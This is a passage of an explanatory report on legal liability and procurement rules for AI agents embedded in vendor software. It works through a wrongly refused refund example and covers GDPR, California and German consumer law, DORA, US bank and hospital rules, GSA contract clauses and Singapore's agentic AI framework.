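The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, uses a different pair of roles. The controller decides why and how to use personal data, and the processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The retailer is normally the controller of its shoppers' data, and the vendor is the processor. If the vendor also used the shoppers' messages to train its own models, it would become a controller for that purpose.

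Controllers can't avoid responsibility by blaming the AI. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues that choosing to use an agent is itself a decision about how to process data, so the controller is responsible for what the agent then does. It cites the Dutch tax authority, whose automated scoring had wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument.

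A vendor can also be responsible for a decision that its customer formally makes. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score that a lender then relies on heavily. The ruling resembles the theory in *Mobley* but rests on a different law.

Under the GDPR, if a controller and a processor are both responsible for the same damage, the affected person can recover full compensation from either one. The one that pays can then claim the other's share from it.

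### Who should answer

Those who would hold the customer, here the retailer, liable usually argue from choice and benefit. The retailer uses the agent to save staff time, writes the refund policy, and can change vendors or buy insurance. Shoppers also know where to find the retailer. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, supports this position with Promise Theory, a way of analysing cooperation between independent parties in which nobody can make a promise on another's behalf. Whoever receives an offer decides whether to accept it, so responsibility shifts toward the recipient. For example, a model only returns text, and the agent that receives the text doesn't have to act on it. Burgess gives the agent's owner ultimate responsibility for the agent, and the end user final responsibility for using the chain of services at all. In this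 account, providers answer mainly for serious bugs where users have accepted terms of use.

The argument depends on the end user having a real chance to refuse. A retailer can't reject individual replies from the model inside its vendor's software, and if the agent was on by default, the retailer may never have accepted it. The shopper who types the request is also an end user, and making the shopper ultimately responsible for a refusal would be absurd. Burgess accepts that negligence elsewhere in the chain could shift responsibility.

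The argument for holding the vendor liable is that it can prevent the most harm. It chooses the model, writes the prompt, builds the tools and sets the defaults, so one fix protects every customer. It can also spread the cost of mistakes across all its customers. Lin uses a hypothetical about a secretly biased tool to argue that a law applying only to customers would let a dishonest vendor escape liability.

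The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. A rule like this would give developers a reason to make their models more reliable, but the model developer in the refund example doesn't know about the vases being sold or the returns policy.

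The same problem limits the vendor's responsibility. A vendor that had to pay for every bad refund decision would have to supervise the policies of thousands of customers or withdraw the feature. Its customers would also have less reason to check their own refund records.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* instead proposes basing each company's responsibility on its contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. It argues that holding one company responsible for everything makes it liable for matters it can neither see nor change. Regulators would still hold the customer primarily responsible but would take account of its suppliers, at least by publishing guidance on what information they should give customers. Microsoft, which sells embedded agents, funded the research, but the proposal would increase suppliers' responsibility, so the funding is no obvious reason to distrust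 it.

On the paper's account, careful monitoring produces evidence that a company knew about a problem, while a company that barely monitors can plausibly claim ignorance. If liability depended only on actual knowledge, a vendor could reduce its liability by testing less. To prevent this, courts and regulators would also have to consider what the company should have known.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* that people's and AI systems' contributions can become so entangled that nobody can trace a result to its source. In such cases, they would stop asking who caused the harm and use strict liability, where a business pays even if it was careful, or no-fault schemes, which pay victims without establishing blame. The loss from refunding deliveries that weren't late is hard to divide because the prompt, the policy and the model were each defensible.

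Treating the shopper's claim separately from the companies' dispute resolves much of the disagreement. The retailer should compensate the shopper in full, whoever caused the mistake, because the shopper can't be expected to investigate a supply chain over $80. The two companies can then divide the cost according to how much control each had and what each knew or should have known, or equally if nobody can tell. The GDPR already works roughly this way. Affected people also need a direct claim against the vendor where the company using the tool can't have known what it was doing, as in Lin's hypothetical. Dividing the cost is the weak point, because outside special legal regimes the contract usually decides the split, and a vendor whose liability is capped at a low amount can leave most of its share with the company using the tool.

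### A wrongly refused refund in California

Suppose the vendor switches the refund agent to a new model. A shopper in California sends a slightly blurred photograph of a vase that arrived broken. The old model would have accepted the photograph, but the new one refuses the $80 refund, even though the retailer's policy clearly entitles the shopper to it.

The retailer owes the refund under its sales contract. AB 316 bars it from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but that adds little here, because the retailer would owe the refund no matter who or what refused it. The shopper can go to small claims court, where the filing fee for a claim of this size is $30.

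Suing the vendor would be much harder. The shopper has no contract with it, and California courts generally don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses. If the agent had refused because of the shopper's surname, the shopper could recover at least $4,000 from the retailer under California's Unruh Civil Rights Act. But that usually requires proof of intentional discrimination, and Mobley's claims of it failed for lack of facts showing intent.

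Most shoppers won't sue over $80. If the new model wrongly refuses 2% of the 5,000 monthly requests, 100 shoppers lose a total of $8,000. If ten complain and get their money, the retailer pays out $800 and keeps the $7,200 it owes the other 90. The retailer gains from the fault until somebody finds it. It can also claim little from the vendor, because the $800 was never its own money. Its real losses are staff time, legal fees and lost customers, and the contract probably excludes some of these.

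### The same refusal in Germany

A shopper in Germany who paid €80 has stronger rights against the retailer. People who buy online can usually cancel within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, and the seller then has to refund them. A blurred photograph is irrelevant to that right, so an agent that demands a clear one is breaking the law. After the 14 days, the shopper can still complain that the vase arrived broken, but may have to accept a replacement before a refund. The newer EU laws add little:

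| Law | Who would answer | Would the shopper get the €80? |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer sales law | Retailer | Yes |
| Product Liability Directive | Vendor, as manufacturer | No. The loss is purely financial. |
| AI Act | Vendor as provider, retailer as deployer | No. The refund agent is probably not high-risk, and the Act doesn't provide compensation. |
| GDPR | Retailer as controller | Probably not, though the shopper can ask for the personal data that the agent used |

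The GDPR also gives people a right to human review of some fully automated decisions, but only if the decision affects them significantly. A refused €80 refund probably wouldn't qualify, but a permanently blocked account might.

Shoppers can recover small losses more easily by claiming together. Under a 2020 EU directive, approved consumer organisations can sue on behalf of many people at once, and Germany has a procedure for this. Such an organisation could claim the €8,000 from a month of wrong refusals, or more if the fault had lasted longer. Only the vendor has the record of refusals, which the organisation would need to find the shoppers who never complained.

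## Rules for banks, hospitals and government buyers

Liability law mostly settles who pays after an agent has caused harm. Banks, hospitals and government agencies also have rules and guidance on how they buy and supervise software, some of which apply before any harm occurs. Regulators wrote most of these for products that a customer chooses, so they work less well when a vendor adds an agent to one the customer already has.

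| Rule | Status | When an agent arrives by update |
|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance on suppliers | Guidance from June 2023 | The bank should look at the vendor again |
| US bank guidance on models | Guidance from April 2026 | It leaves out generative and agentic AI |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act | EU law, applied since January 2025 | Authorities can question the most important suppliers directly |
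| US certification of health-record software | Voluntary scheme, with a proposal to remove the AI descriptions | The developer describes the tool if it supports decisions |
| White House memo M-25-22 | Issued to US federal agencies in April 2025 | The vendor gives notice first, but common office software is largely exempt |
| General Services Administration clause | Contract term, mandatory in new contracts it covers since 19 October 2026 | The agency can test the agent and stop using it |
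| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Voluntary guidance from January 2026 | The company assesses and limits the agent before using it |

### US banks

The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervise most American banks, issued joint guidance on third-party relationships in June 2023. It covers each stage of a bank's relationship with a supplier, from planning, due diligence and contract negotiation to monitoring and termination. The regulators expect banks to do more of this work for suppliers that support critical activities. A bank that hands work to a supplier is still responsible for making sure it is done safely and legally.

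Suppose a bank uses the same help-desk platform as the retailer, and an update lets the agent refund account fees of up to $200. The bank finished its planning, due diligence and contract negotiation years ago, so it can catch the change only at the monitoring stage. A careful bank would review the vendor again because the platform can now spend the bank's money. But the regulators addressed the guidance to banks, so the vendor has to warn the bank about the agent only if their contract requires it.

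Banks have separate guidance for models, such as the formulas that score loan applicants. Regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026, in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new version excludes generative and agentic AI because the OCC considers them "novel and rapidly evolving". It can therefore cover a loan-scoring formula that a bank buys from a vendor, but not an agent that reads the score and writes to the applicant.

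The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that agents still fall under the general expectations for risk management and governance that apply to everything a bank does. An examiner could object to a bank that let an agent refund fees without any limit, but the bank can't look up how many test cases regulators would consider enough. Even for models the guidance covers, KPMG (2026) says supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but only where poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

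The regulators plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, before deciding what to do next. Waiting is reasonable for a detailed testing standard, because vendors replace models so quickly that one written in April could have been out of date by autumn. But a bank should know what each agent can do without approval and who can stop it, whichever model the agent runs on, and the regulators could already have asked for that.

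### Overseeing suppliers directly in the EU

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies. Like the American guidance, it requires each company to manage its own technology suppliers. It also lets EU authorities oversee the most important suppliers directly. A 1962 law lets American regulators examine some companies that serve banks, but DORA creates a public list of these most important suppliers and gives each one a permanent overseer.

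RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains that three European authorities, one each for banking, insurance and securities markets, jointly decide which technology suppliers are "critical" and choose one of the three as each supplier's Lead Overseer. They started from financial companies' registers of their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Suppliers could object before the decision became final.

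The first list of technology providers considered critical to the financial sector appeared on 18 November 2025 and has 19 companies, the law firm HSF Kramer reports. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* names eight of them: AWS, Bloomberg, Google Cloud, IBM, London Stock Exchange Group, Microsoft, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services. The other 11 are Accenture, Capgemini, Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Equinix, FIS, InterXion, Kyndryl, NTT Data, Oracle and SAP.

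That first list includes some large vendors of embedded agents, such as Microsoft, SAP and Oracle, but not Salesforce, ServiceNow, or the model developers OpenAI and Anthropic. A supplier can apply to join, but few are likely to ask for more supervision unless their customers want it.

The overseers assess a supplier's risk management and governance, including how it reports incidents, uses subcontractors and secures its systems, according to Morgan Lewis (2025), a law firm. They can also carry out audits and possibly on-site inspections, as the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge notes. The Act gives them different degrees of force for different steps:

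| Step | What happens if the supplier refuses |
|---|---|
| Demand documents, investigate or inspect | A daily penalty of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months |
| Recommend a change, such as better security or less subcontracting | The supplier has to explain itself, and the overseer can publish the refusal |
| Last resort | National authorities can make financial companies suspend or end their use of the service |

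For a supplier with worldwide sales of €100 billion a year, the maximum penalty would be about €2.7 million a day, or roughly €500 million over six months, which is a strong incentive to hand over documents. But the overseer can't directly order the supplier to change its product. As a last resort, a regulator can make customers stop using the product, though it would hesitate to make hundreds of banks stop using Microsoft's software over one badly designed agent.

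Microsoft plans to turn on Anthropic's models for European customers on 9 December 2026. Under the Act, Microsoft's overseer could ask how the company chose Anthropic as a subprocessor, what it checked and how it would handle a failure. The overseer doesn't approve new features in advance, so a German bank would still have to find the setting and decide for itself. For financial companies, "nothing changes in terms of their own responsibility", according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*.

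The Act also focuses mainly on keeping services running and secure, so inspectors may never notice an agent that stays online and leaks no data but wrongly refuses 2% of fee refunds.

### Hospitals and the tools in their record systems

American hospitals buy much of their predictive software from the company that supplies their electronic health records. A typical tool estimates which patients are likely to develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, influences these tools by certifying the record systems. Certification is voluntary, but Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96% of hospitals use certified software, so a developer that stayed out would lose most of its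 market.

Since the start of 2025, a certified system has had to give users plain descriptions of the predictive tools its developer supplies. Each description has 31 items, which ONC calls "source attributes". They cover the tool's purpose, the uses its developer warns against, the data behind it, its measured performance, how the developer tested it for fairness, and how often it is updated. Under ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), the system must also let a limited set of identified users select which tools are active. A hospital therefore has both the descriptions and the control, which the retailer would have to request from its help-desk vendor.

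The rule doesn't set a minimum level of performance. A developer can report that its tool misses a third of sepsis cases and still keep its certificate. For some items, such as validation by outsiders, the developer can state that no information is available.

The rule would cover some agents. According to an article on Mondaq, large language models, which drive most agents, will probably count as predictive tools if the developer of a certified system supplies them and staff use them to support decisions. Suppose an update adds an agent that ranks patients' messages by urgency and books their appointments. The developer would probably have to describe the ranking, because it supports a decision about care. The developer may not have to describe the booking, even though a wrongly cancelled appointment could also harm a patient. The source attributes also don't include a list of what an agent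 may change without approval.

ONC has proposed to "fully remove" the requirements for these AI descriptions, which it calls model cards. According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, the proposed rule (HTI-5) would drop 34 of the scheme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven more, including the one that covers model cards. The agency wants to reduce costs for developers and argues that the affected criteria duplicate other rules, impede innovation or cover functions that are already well established. A hospital that relies on the descriptions should check whether ONC has made the proposal final and, either way, ask its developer to commit by contract to providing them.

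The argument about duplication is hard to apply to these descriptions. A hospital can test a sepsis tool on its own patients, but it can't work out which patients the developer trained it on, and no other federal rule clearly requires developers to publish that for every such tool. ONC's argument about cost is stronger, because filling in 31 items for a minor scheduling tool takes time and few hospitals would read them. A shorter list for low-risk tools would have answered that objection.

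### How many hospitals check for themselves

A description helps only if the hospital acts on it. Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Health Affairs*, used a 2023 American Hospital Association survey to count how many hospitals test their tools. Of the 2,425 hospitals that responded, 65% used predictive models. The percentages below are shares of that 65%.

| | Share of hospitals using predictive models |
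|---|---|
| Used models from their record-system developer | 79% |
| Checked accuracy on their own patients' data | 61% |
| Checked for bias on their own patients' data | 44% |

More than half had therefore not checked locally for bias. Hospitals reported their own practices in the survey, and a hospital that checked only one of its ten models could presumably answer yes, so the share of models checked may well be lower than the share of hospitals that reported checking. The survey also predates both the certification rule and most embedded agents, and hospitals may have improved since.

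In the same study, hospitals with high operating margins, members of larger health systems, and hospitals that built their own models were more likely to check their models. One would expect this if checking takes money and specialists. Patients at a poor rural hospital are therefore more likely to be assessed by a tool that nobody has tested on people like them.

### What federal agencies ask for

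OMB, the White House budget office, also sets rules for how US agencies buy AI. Its memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), calls for contract terms that require a vendor to notify the agency before adding new AI features or components, which the retailer's vendor did not have to do.

The memo has an exception, however, for AI in common commercial products. OMB tells agencies to consider whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial purposes other than AI. An ordinary word processor that uses AI to suggest text or correct spelling would probably be exempt. The law firm Covington (2025) says the policy targets software that is "primarily used for its AI capabilities".

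The distinction made sense for spelling correction, but a word processor still has substantial other purposes after an update adds an agent that can edit shared files and send email. An agency could argue that OMB meant to exempt only minor functions, since its examples are minor. The vendor could reply that people still buy the product to write documents. So agencies have the weakest right to advance notice for the products in which vendors are most likely to add agents without announcing them.

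The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many other agencies use, nearly repeated this exception. Its June 2026 draft clause excluded AI embedded in common commercial products, such as word processors and maps, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. But the final clause covers agentic systems, document tools and productivity tools wherever a large language model is a "material feature" and handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

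GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, which lets an agency change its buying rules before it completes formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that officials may add it to existing contracts but don't have to. An agency that signed a contract for its office suite in 2024 could therefore receive an agent through a software update and have none of the new rights.

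Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, goes through the terms that matter most when a product changes:

| Term | What the contractor must do | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes | Report a material change that weakens guardrails or worsens performance within seven days of identifying it | The agency may learn of the change after it has happened |
| Replacement models | Let the agency try the new model alongside the old one, for 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one | The contractor only has to make "reasonable efforts" |
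| Testing | Help the agency run its own automated tests on the system its staff actually use | The contractor only has to make "best efforts" to provide the tools |
| Records | Supply a summary of the agent's intermediate actions, its sources and any access by human reviewers | It covers only what the system records |

The agency can also suspend its use of the model at any time. GSA's June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem.

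The clause overrides conflicting terms in the vendor's contract, so a federal agency could use its right to test even if that contract banned benchmarking, as Salesforce's standard agreement does.

None of the four terms clearly requires a vendor to notify an agency before adding a new agent. A new agent doesn't replace a model, and the vendor will regard it as an improvement, not a harmful change. If the vendor raised an agent's refund limit from $200 to $500, the agency could argue that this weakened a constraint on the agent's behaviour, but the vendor's report could still arrive a week after it noticed the change. OMB asks for the right kind of notice but exempts many of the products that GSA covers, and GSA asks for a different kind. An agency that wants the right kind of notice for those products should write the OMB term into its office-software contracts even where the memo doesn't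 require it.

The trial period also shrinks when the contractor doesn't control the model. If a separate model developer retires it, the contractor has five business days to pass on the developer's notice and must make best efforts to offer the successor once it is available. Zava gives a recent case. On 30 September 2026 Anthropic told developers that it would retire one of its Claude models 61 days later, on 30 November. A contractor that used all five business days would have told the agency on 7 October, with 54 days left. That allows a 30-day trial if the contractor connects the new model within about three weeks.

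If the government ends a contract because of the contractor's failure, the clause caps the contractor's liability for the cost of removing the system at 25% of the affected order. For a $240,000 help desk order, the cap would be $60,000.

### Singapore's voluntary framework

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It is voluntary guidance for any organisation that uses agents, whatever its sector. The framework recommends that organisations assess and limit an agent's risks in advance, keep people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and give users the information and training they need to use the agent responsibly.

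This framework is closer to the retailer's problem than anything American banks have, because the authority wrote it for agents. An organisation following it would decide which tools and data the refund agent needs, and which actions a person must approve, before the agent starts work. But an agent embedded in a vendor's software may start work before the organisation notices. The retailer could still use the framework by treating each notice from its vendor as a proposal to deploy something new, but the framework does not require the vendor to send the notice or build the controls.

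### One supervisor or thousands of customers

Supervising a vendor once should take much less work than having every customer check it. PayTechLaw puts the EU's new oversight staff at about 30 people for the 19 designated suppliers. At 1,700 working hours each per year, that is 51,000 hours, or about 2,700 per supplier. If 1,000 banks each spent 40 hours a year checking the same supplier, the total would be 40,000 hours, about 15 times as many.

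The banks save that time only if they can rely on what the overseers find. At present the banks keep all their own duties, so the overseers' hours are added to theirs. The 2,700 hours also have to cover everything a company the size of Microsoft sells to the financial sector, so very few will go to any one agent.

The hospital survey is a strong argument against leaving everything to customers, because many hospitals didn't do the checks and those that did were disproportionately the richer ones. A central body could hire specialists and publish results that even the poorest hospital could use. But hospitals would still need local tests, because a tool that works well across the country may do badly in a town with many elderly residents. Following the GSA clause would be a sensible way to divide the work, with the vendor providing the means of testing its live product and the customer supplying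 the cases. If the vendor also supplied a ready-made test that a hospital without data scientists could run on its own records, far more than 44% might check for bias.

Bargaining power varies even more. An EU overseer can demand documents and impose a penalty, whereas a single bank can only ask, or threaten to leave a supplier it may be unable to replace. The US government is one of the largest software customers in the world, and it still had to compromise. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported in August that Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir had major objections to GSA's revised draft. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw it. The final version relies heavily on "reasonable efforts" and "best efforts", and a trade group still warned that parts of it could keep technology companies out of the government market.

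A powerful supervisor can also misuse its position. The GSA clause lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content" but doesn't define the phrase. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, who fears officials could refuse to work with a company because they dislike its model's output. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final wording reduces this risk compared with the drafts but doesn't remove it. A vendor with thousands of separate customers wouldn't face that kind of pressure from any one of them. The risk of misuse is a good reason to limit a supervisor to published tests of things like error rates, security and whether the stop switch works.

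For most embedded agents this choice doesn't arise yet, because nobody supervises the vendor. The binding rules above don't reach a retailer's help desk unless its vendor also sells to a bank or a government agency. If it does, the retailer may benefit indirectly, for example by getting the record of the agent's actions that the vendor built for a federal agency. Zava recommends that private buyers copy the structure of the GSA clause at their next renewal, without assuming that they have GSA's bargaining power. The retailer should start with features the vendor has already built for larger customers.
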